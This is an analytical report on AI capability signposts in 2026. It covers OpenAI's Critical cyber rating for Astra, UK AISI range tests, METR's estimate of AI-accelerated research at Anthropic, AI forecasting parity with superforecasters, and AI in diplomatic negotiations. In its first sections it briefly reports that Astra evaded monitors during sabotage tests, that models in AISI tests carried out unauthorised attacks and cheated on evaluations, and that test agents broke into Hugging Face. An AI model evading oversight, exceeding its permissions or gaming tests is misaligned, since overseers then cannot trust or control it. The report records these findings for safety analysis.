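OpenAI reacted to the first Astra finding within a day by pausing any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Those rules included isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the model itself. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. It told reporters that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

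The best-known pause of that summer was a response to a security breach rather than to the Astra finding. Shortly before that finding, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its research computers. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, and when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, many Astra workloads were also still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, so the delay does not measure the effect of the threshold alone.

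OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

The large training run resumed on 28 August, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the formal finding. Under a Critical rating, OpenAI could still release the model if it judged its safeguards sufficient. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Outsiders had 27 days between the first public warning and the release. Monitoring had also become less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, and it sometimes evaded the company's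 monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

Anthropic also acted after its own crossing. On 30 November, 20 days after the filing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

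### What outside testers found

AISI runs its cyber tests on simulated networks called ranges. In April, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a range that represents a small, weakly defended company network to which the attacker already has access. AISI concluded that the model could attack real systems of that kind, but warned that its ranges lacked some security features that make real networks harder to attack. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

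AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* recounts that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, but its next estimate was about every four months. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and about eightfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the test, so it could no longer measure the full extent of their abilities.

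AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Chen's *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives 12 successes in 12 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

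The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network was smaller than most companies', and nobody was defending it in real time. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI had intended. The results do not show whether Astra could stay hidden in a live network or do damage there, but AISI regards them as a lower limit on what the models can do. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress had surprised AISI, and Chen writes that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year.

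These results support OpenAI's ratings indirectly. AISI found a sharp difference between Sol and Astra, the two models OpenAI had placed on either side of its Critical threshold, though AISI did not apply OpenAI's definition of Critical. The security firm Irregular also found a sharp difference between them. It tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra on easy challenges, and from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones.

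The best outside evidence on AI-accelerated research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, five days before Anthropic's filing. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

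METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measurement, based on an index that combines models' scores on many tests, gives a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

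METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not apply to messier work. Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the published version to avoid helping competitors. The study therefore makes Anthropic's November finding credible, but it cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

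### How far to trust the clock

That uncertainty matters because imprecise evidence is being compared with an exact threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Someone who rounded that to 2 could have dated the crossing to August instead of November.

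Definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous edition. The policy behind the report went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July. A revision can improve a threshold. In May, METR (2026) criticised the argument in Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and the current definition covers that case. But even a better definition makes new crossings hard to compare with earlier ones, much as a new definition of unemployment makes this year's rate hard to compare with last year's. To compare crossings over time, analysts would need to apply one fixed definition to both old and new models.

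A deeper problem is that developers mostly judge their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the company's new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A company that would have to slow down once its model crosses a danger threshold has a reason to find that it hasn't. It could also have a reason to announce a crossing, since a dangerous model is impressive. Outside tests are sometimes less flattering. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best respects its instructions and limits. In simulations later that month, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The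 two used different tests, so both results may be right, but someone who read only OpenAI's page would have been too reassured.

Independent testers also face measurement problems. AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which could make them look more capable than they are. It also found that giving a model more computing power can raise its measured ability, so testers who set a tight limit could date a capability too late.

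Defenders of the thresholds can reply that precautionary dating errs on the early side. If a developer declares a crossing as soon as it can no longer rule one out, the capability will arrive on that date or later. A false alarm wastes money and time, but people could die if the warning comes late. Early dates also set a stricter test for coordination tools. Any tool in use before the precautionary date was certainly in time, though a tool adopted later may still have preceded the capability. Astra fits this reply well, since OpenAI gave its warning 25 days before it confirmed the crossing.

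The reply works only if the developer has a relevant threshold and applies it promptly. Mythos Preview is a case where the threshold was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold. If they had, the November date was almost four months late, even though Anthropic based it on expected progress, which could have made it early. Precautions can also start later than they seem to. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that screen for chemical and biological misuse, which, according to ai.rud.is, it had not noticed earlier.

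A range of dates would represent this evidence better than a single day. Critical cyber ability in OpenAI's models arrived within a range of about two months. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was rated High and never solved Zero Energy, and on 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. For AI research at double speed, the range begins in mid-July 2026 and has no firm end, because Anthropic has not yet found that a current model meets the threshold. The 2025 biology dates mark when two companies stopped being sure that their models were safe without extra protection, and the abilities may have come later.

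Even an exact date would show only when the model's developer had the capability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, reach the same level later. In July 2026 AISI found that the best of them matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, an open-weight equivalent of Astra would appear between January and April 2027.

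## Can AI forecast geopolitical events as well as the best people?

AI forecasting systems caught up with top human forecasters in the summer of 2026, at about the time OpenAI's models reached Critical cyber capability. They did so on typical forecasting contest questions, which cover a mix of subjects and have answers within weeks or months. *Forecasting parity* means that AI forecasts are statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of top human forecasters on the same questions. A foreign ministry would mostly want to ask about wars, treaties and how a rival would respond to an offer. There is much less evidence about how well AI forecasts these, because hardly anyone has scored it on them separately.

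### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If someone gives a ceasefire a 70 per cent chance and the fighting goes on, they may have judged badly or just been unlucky. Contest organisers therefore average scores over many questions, often using the *Brier score*. This is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

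Take a forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance that a ceasefire will last until the end of March and a 30 per cent chance that a certain president will resign by June. The ceasefire lasts and the president stays. The scores are:

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average score is 0.065, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance expects to score 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming it is certain.

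The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study of AI signposts described earlier, converts these scores to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always guessing 50 per cent scores 50, perfect foresight scores 100, and the forecaster above scores 74.5. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, so even the best forecasters are closer to guesswork than to perfect foresight. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that someone could also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to each of a list of events that all then happened.

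### ForecastBench and its baseline from 2024

The institute also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that models therefore cannot have learned the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software writes from templates using sources such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions*, which come from public forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

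The human baseline is much older than most of the AI forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. AI systems have been answering different questions since then, some easier and some harder, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

On a market question, the adjustment subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. If the price implies a 60 per cent chance and the event happens, the market's error is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70 per cent has an error of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.07, so the forecaster did better than the market. For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty from how other forecasters did. The two kinds of question count equally in the human baseline, which makes it rather fragile. By August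 2026, half of it rested on 521 dataset questions and the other half on only 57 market questions.

Superforecasters still led in October 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, named GPT-4.5 as the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101. But on 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, made by the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is old or irrelevant, and asks several models for a forecast. Another model then weighs their reasoning and produces the final number.

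The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would give the superforecasters a lead at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the usual limit for calling a difference real. But a high p-value shows only that the data are insufficient to tell who is better. A small enough contest would produce one even if the superforecasters were well ahead, so a value of 0.14 is weak support for parity. The Forecasting Research Institute added that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time.

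Cassi was the first AI system from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions alone. By the autumn, Harford found that the best specialised systems scored 68.8 on the overall index, a tenth of a point behind the superforecasters. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. It does not appear to have published results by early December. Until it does, ForecastBench cannot strictly establish parity as defined above, because people and AI systems have not answered the same questions.

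### People and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by asking people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the Pros' answers into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not get onto the team through good luck on the 99 questions used for the comparison.

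The head-to-head score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70 per cent chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57 per cent, and −1.25 means they gave it about 69 per cent. The intervals up to spring 2026 in the table below are from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

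| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is a rough calculation from that p-value. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence against a real lead for the Pros. The bots had already closed nearly all of a 20-point gap between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

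Individual people still did best. Pros took nine of the top ten individual places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Much of the bots' strength comes from combining several good ones, since the best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Adding weak bots makes the combination worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

AI systems have also done very well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament run by Metaculus. In the Spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, people finished first and second and the company Preseen's AI came third, according to Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI system from the London company Mantic then won the Summer Cup, beating all 676 human entrants, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent.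 The Fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

The article's headline calls the 676 people superforecasters, but Metaculus opens the Cup to new forecasters as well as experienced ones. Many of them answer only a few questions, which makes a high rank look more impressive than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring one of Metaculus' own bots placed 33rd among 1,130 people, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen and so might have been tempted to make more of results like these, compares them to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Finishing ahead of everyone is still a strong result, but the smaller contests against the Pros are a better measure of parity.

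### Are these the right people and the right questions?

The best-known critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity announcement, mainly objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts collected only once, in 2024. That criticism of ForecastBench is fair, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, where people and bots compete afresh each season. Good Judgment cited the Metaculus contests as support, noting that the Pros had led every one by a large margin, but their lead in spring 2026 was small and not statistically significant.

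The age of the superforecaster baseline may also matter less than it seems. The superforecasters may have received questions on which the market was unusually easy or hard to beat, so Dominus corrected for this on the market questions. Their score barely changed, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But no correction can show how well the same people would do today, with two more years of practice and AI tools of their own.

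Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked individually and under severe time pressure. As far as the company knows, the organisers assigned three people to each question, and about eight answered on average. Good Judgment normally uses at least 16, who can challenge one another and revise their forecasts as news comes in. It also cites experimental evidence that teams beat individuals. Metaculus only partly addresses this objection, because its Pro "team" forecast combines forecasts that people made separately.

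The best human teams may still be ahead. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander roughly estimates forecasting skill on a scale where an average person scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. He puts the best AI forecaster at about 30, professional superforecasters at 35, and the world's best forecasting team, in ideal conditions, at 40 to 50. Some of these numbers are guesses, and the AI figure predates the summer's results.

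AI's speed and lower cost partly make up for such a gap in accuracy. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters for a problem takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. During talks, a delegation might want a hundred forecasts by the next morning, and a slightly less accurate AI would be far more useful for that than a team of superforecasters.

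The choice of questions is a more serious problem for anyone interested in diplomacy. Forecasting Research Institute staff consider market questions a better test of human-like judgement because many concern new, one-off events. But Good Judgment points out that the institute's own examples included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate statistics would help a forecaster a great deal with those questions.

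Metaculus' questions cover economics, health, sport and cryptocurrency as well as politics and nuclear risk, though Alexander describes them as mostly geopolitical. The two typical examples in its spring analysis are about Tesla's deliveries and a stock-market filing by OpenAI. That analysis breaks down the scores by question format but not by subject. The bots did a little worse than the Pros on yes/no questions (−2.51) and better on questions with numerical answers (3.47). Many geopolitical questions have yes/no answers, so this hints that people still have an advantage on them, but Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to support conclusions.

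Neither the institute's parity announcement nor Metaculus' spring analysis gives a separate score for geopolitics, and such a score would have been very uncertain. If a quarter of the 99 shared questions in spring had been geopolitical, the confidence interval for that quarter would have been about twice as wide as for the full set, or roughly 7 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish parity from a substantial human lead.

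The questions also have short horizons. Every question in Metaculus' spring contest had an answer by May, and Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions answered so far are mostly those with the nearest deadlines. An arms-control treaty might run for ten years, and nobody can yet know how well today's AI forecasts that far ahead.

### Do the models just copy the market?

ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A model could repeat that price and get a respectable score without any insight. In one clear case, according to the benchmark's managers (quoted by Good Judgment), GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and it gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions.

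Copying appears to be common. Dominus tested whether each of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, beat the price it was given. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the few that would look good by luck in a group that large.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Dominus calculates that someone who copied every price would have scored 70.9 on the market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36 per cent looked about right. So the copying objection is correct about most AI entrants, but it does not explain why the best one did about as well as people who had the same information.

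When each is tested alone, without the correction, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi's advantage over the price and 0.017 for the superforecasters'. Dominus thinks it fair to test them alone because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the only human experts on the board. The institute had singled out Cassi because it was the top AI system in a ranking based on many of the same questions, so some of its lead may be luck.

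An earlier study by the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), was less favourable to AI. It examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading general models added almost no information beyond the market price, that this had not improved as models grew, and that superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The two studies are compatible if Cassi's research software does something that a general model does not do by itself. But both rely on the same single round of human forecasts.

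Good Judgment's other evidence is a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. By the system's own account, one of its forecasts relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100 per cent chance while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score was better than the market's by less than 0.01. It would take many such cases to show that superforecasters reliably outperform the market.

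Dependence on market prices matters a great deal for negotiation, because nobody runs a public market on whether a particular minister would accept a particular clause. ForecastBench runs its own set of simple models both with and without the price. On market questions, they typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50 per cent. Those models could not search the news, so a system like Cassi's would presumably do much better than they did without a price, but we don't know how much better because outside entrants have not been tested both ways.

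### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Ordinary contest questions ask what will happen. A negotiator needs to know what will happen if one side makes a certain offer, and how that differs from what will happen if it doesn't. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if a particular event occurs. A *causal forecast* estimates how much that event would change the probability of the outcome.

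The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a government is considering offering sanctions relief in the hope that a rival will stop testing missiles. Relations are warm in half of all possible futures and cold in the other half. The government makes the offer in 80 per cent of the warm futures and 20 per cent of the cold ones. The rival stops testing in 70 per cent of the warm futures and 20 per cent of the cold ones, *whether or not it gets an offer*.

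Among 100 such futures, the government makes the offer in 50, 40 warm and 10 cold. The rival stops testing in 28 of the warm ones and 2 of the cold ones, which is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. Of the 50 futures without an offer, 10 are warm and 40 are cold. The rival stops in 7 of the warm ones and 8 of the cold ones, which is 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent. An excellent conditional forecaster would therefore report 60 per cent with an offer and 30 per cent without. The government might conclude that its offer would double the chance of success, even though the offer has no effect.

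The remedy is to compare futures that differ only in the offer. If relations are warm in both, the chance is 70 per cent with or without the offer. Real talks involve many such background conditions, and ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander reports that forecasting researchers have suggested AI could work through them all, which no human team would attempt. At least one company is trying something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method can only correct for conditions that somebody has thought to include.

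Little is known about AI's skill at either kind of forecast, and the early results were poor. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the questions. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems were better than an average smart person at this, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute expects to have a better measurement in a few months.

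Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because no one can observe what the rejected option would have led to. The institute's solution is to use *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision, and replay it many times to measure the decision's effect. If AI systems cannot distinguish what usually follows a decision from what the decision would cause in a game, diplomats should not trust them to do so in a crisis. Success in the game would be less informative than failure, since real governments have secrets and motives that *Freeciv* does not model.

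Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, which would make it harder to negotiate about AI itself. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. They were proved wrong within a few months. If two governments both relied on forecasts like that one, they would agree on what to expect but design a treaty for less capable AI than they would face.

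### A stricter parity signpost

Under the usual definition, AI has reached parity with the best human forecasters if a contest fails to show a difference between them. A better test would require evidence that any human advantage is small, and would use the questions that negotiators ask.

An AI system meets the stricter signpost if, in a single contest against a team of at least ten superforecasters, the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its head-to-head score is above −3 on at least 300 geopolitical questions and above −5 on at least 100 conditional ones.

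The contest would also need these rules:

- Serving or former diplomats choose the questions, and no public market has a price for them.
- At least a third of the questions have deadlines six months or more away.
- Both sides answer at the same time and may revise their answers. The human team may discuss them.
- The organisers name the AI system to be tested before the contest begins, so that nobody can pick the luckiest of many entrants afterwards.

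If the superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance to what happened, a score of −3 corresponds to an AI forecast of about 68 per cent, and −5 to about 67. A government could reasonably ignore a gap of that size. Neither of Metaculus' 2026 contests would have met the −3 limit, even on its own mixture of subjects, because the intervals extended down to −4.87 in spring and about −6.5 in summer. With scores as variable as those in spring, a system as good as the superforecasters would have about a four in five chance of passing each part. The organisers would have to ask far more than 100 conditional questions, because they could score only those whose condition came true.

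The two versions do differently on the five tests for a signpost set out earlier.

| Test | Ordinary parity | Stricter parity |
|---|---|---|
| Appears early | Yes, it has largely arrived | Probably, since a ministry would want such evidence before relying on AI |
| Much likelier if coordination is ahead | No, general AI progress produces it in either case | Somewhat, because it measures a skill that bargaining requires |
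| Visible to outsiders | Yes, on public leaderboards | Yes, if the organisers publish the questions and scores |
| Hard to game | Partly, as entrants can copy prices and train on known data sources | Mostly, though a developer could still tune a system to the format |
| A decision depends on it | Hardly any | Whether rivals should try a shared forecasting system |

Ordinary parity fails the second test badly. The institute announced it only 22 days before OpenAI's first warning about Astra's cyber abilities, and better general models probably contributed to both. Stricter parity would partly share this weakness, since a model that understands a rival government better may also be better at deceiving it. But it would be more useful for decisions, because two governments could cite the AI's record on questions like their own before agreeing to consult the same forecasts in a dispute.

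## Do negotiators use AI advice in real talks?

Some diplomats now use AI to prepare for talks. In the best-documented recent cases, each side used its own tools for its own purposes, or only a mediator used AI. Using AI to read documents faster and argue its case better may help a delegation get better terms without making a deal more likely. Rivals using AI together would be better evidence that it helps them agree.

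### Five steps from preparation to an agreed text

Suppose two countries are negotiating over a river. The upstream country wants to store water behind its dam in summer to generate electricity in winter. The downstream country needs the water for its crops in summer. Their use of AI could go through five steps.

| Step | What happens in the river talks |
|---|---|
| Private preparation | The upstream delegation has an AI system summarise ten years of its neighbour's speeches about water |
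| Drafting | The system writes a first proposal, which the delegation's lawyers edit |
| Changed position | The system's analysis persuades the delegation that it can release more water in July at little cost, so it drops an objection |
| Shared tool | Both delegations test their proposals on the same AI model of the river and accept its estimates |
| Adopted text | An AI mediator hears both sides and writes a clause that both governments sign |

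AI help with preparation and drafting can benefit one side without helping the two sides coordinate. In the earlier bargaining example, where both sides would accept any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65, AI coaching might win A 0.62 instead of 0.55, but the two would have reached a deal anyway. If coaching encourages both sides to hold out for more, they could lose the deal. A delegation changing its position after AI advice is also ambiguous evidence of coordination, because the same analysis could lead one delegation to concede and another to raise its demands.

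A shared tool is stronger evidence of coordination than a tool only one side uses, because each side gives up some control over the facts, and rivals who share an estimate have one less reason to fight. AI-drafted text that both sides adopt is stronger evidence still, because it shows that AI produced terms they could both accept. The tool has to bear on the substance of the talks, so sharing transcription software is little evidence of coordination.

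AI advice can sometimes help both sides even when only one uses it. A small delegation that has been blocking a 300-page draft out of caution may stop once AI helps it understand the text. But outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a delegation using the same software to find loopholes, so private use is weak evidence that AI helps rivals coordinate, even when its effects are good.

Negotiators accepted a shared computer model long before modern AI. In the UN talks on the law of the sea in the 1970s, India proposed on behalf of developing countries that companies pay an upfront fee of $60 million for each deep-seabed site they mined. The United States wanted no upfront fee. Roger Fisher and William Ury write in *Getting to Yes* that both sides gradually came to regard an economic model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as objective. The Indian delegate learned from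 it that the proposed fee, due five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible, while the Americans learned that companies could afford some upfront fee. Both countries reconsidered. The model was far simpler than today's AI, which suggests that trust can matter more than technical skill in getting rivals to share a tool.

### Dmitriev's two questions

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy and head of the country's sovereign wealth fund, told journalists that AI certainly helps with preparing for negotiations. According to *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, he said users can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must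 always check the answers.

A Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), states that Dmitriev, one of Russia's negotiators on the war, uses AI to analyse drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine. That would be unsurprising given his role, but neither the quotation in that report nor ПРАЙМ's account mentions Ukraine, and he seems to have been describing negotiations in general. The headline of Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that he allowed that negotiators might use Russian models.

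His remarks are therefore decent evidence of AI use in private preparation but weaker evidence of its use in drafting. His second question is mainly about advantage, but in the fuller version that 24 Канал quotes, he would also ask how the agreement could resolve Russia's concerns. A deal that does this may last longer. A negotiator looking for common ground would go on to ask which version Ukraine could accept, and the same model could try to answer that.

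Dmitriev also had reasons to exaggerate. He was speaking at an AI conference held by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and he praised Russian models as able to help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough". He did not say which models he used. Two days earlier, according to Life.ru, he had cited an answer from Grok, an American chatbot, to support a claim that Russia leads the world in accessible energy for AI.

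### "Probably written by ChatGPT"

In April 2026 US Vice President JD Vance disparaged a peace proposal in the Iran war by suggesting that AI had written it. The United States and Iran had just announced a two-week ceasefire, and President Trump had called a ten-point Iranian plan a workable basis for talks. When critics asked whether Trump had accepted Iran's demands, Vance replied on 8 April that three different ten-point proposals were circulating. The Washington Examiner's *Vance attempts to clear up confusion around three Iran war peace proposals* quotes him as saying that the first "we think, frankly, was probably written by ChatGPT".

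According to NDTV, Vance said that Iran had submitted this version to the American negotiators Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, who threw it out. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, confirmed that Trump's team had discarded Iran's original plan as unserious, but her quoted statements do not mention ChatGPT. **The claim about ChatGPT is an allegation**, which Vance himself qualified with "probably", and none of the reports quotes evidence for it. They also include no Iranian reply to it, although Al Jazeera's *Has Iran’s 10-point plan changed, as JD Vance claims?* quotes Iran's foreign ministry dismissing an American plan as "maximalist" and "illogical".

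If Vance was right, one side drafted a proposal with AI and the other side rejected it. That would not show that AI made the proposal worse, because the Americans might have rejected the same demands if a person had written them. Vance said the version the Americans took seriously came out of exchanges involving Pakistani mediators.

The same dispute shows how a shared AI tool might help. In the Persian text of the plan, Iran's Supreme National Security Council wrote that the United States had agreed in principle to accept uranium enrichment. Al Jazeera reports that the English text allegedly left this out. The two governments also disagreed about whether the ceasefire covered Lebanon, which Vance called a "legitimate misunderstanding". An AI system that both delegations trusted could have compared the two texts line by line and prompted the delegations to clarify whether Lebanon was included.

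This would help only if the differences were mistakes. Negotiators sometimes leave a text vague on purpose so that each government can defend it at home, and both governments were presenting the ceasefire as a victory.

### What foreign ministries have built

The German Foreign Office has a data lab that now works mostly on AI tools, especially for analysing documents and supporting negotiations. Raphael Leuner, one of its data scientists, described this work at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 (Digital Watch, *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy*, 2026). The German government decided in 2021 to set up data labs in its ministries, and it soon had 16. Diplomats have to read large numbers of documents to work out what other countries want and how companies, academics and campaigners are influencing them. Leuner argued that traditional government software projects, which took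 two years, were too slow for this.

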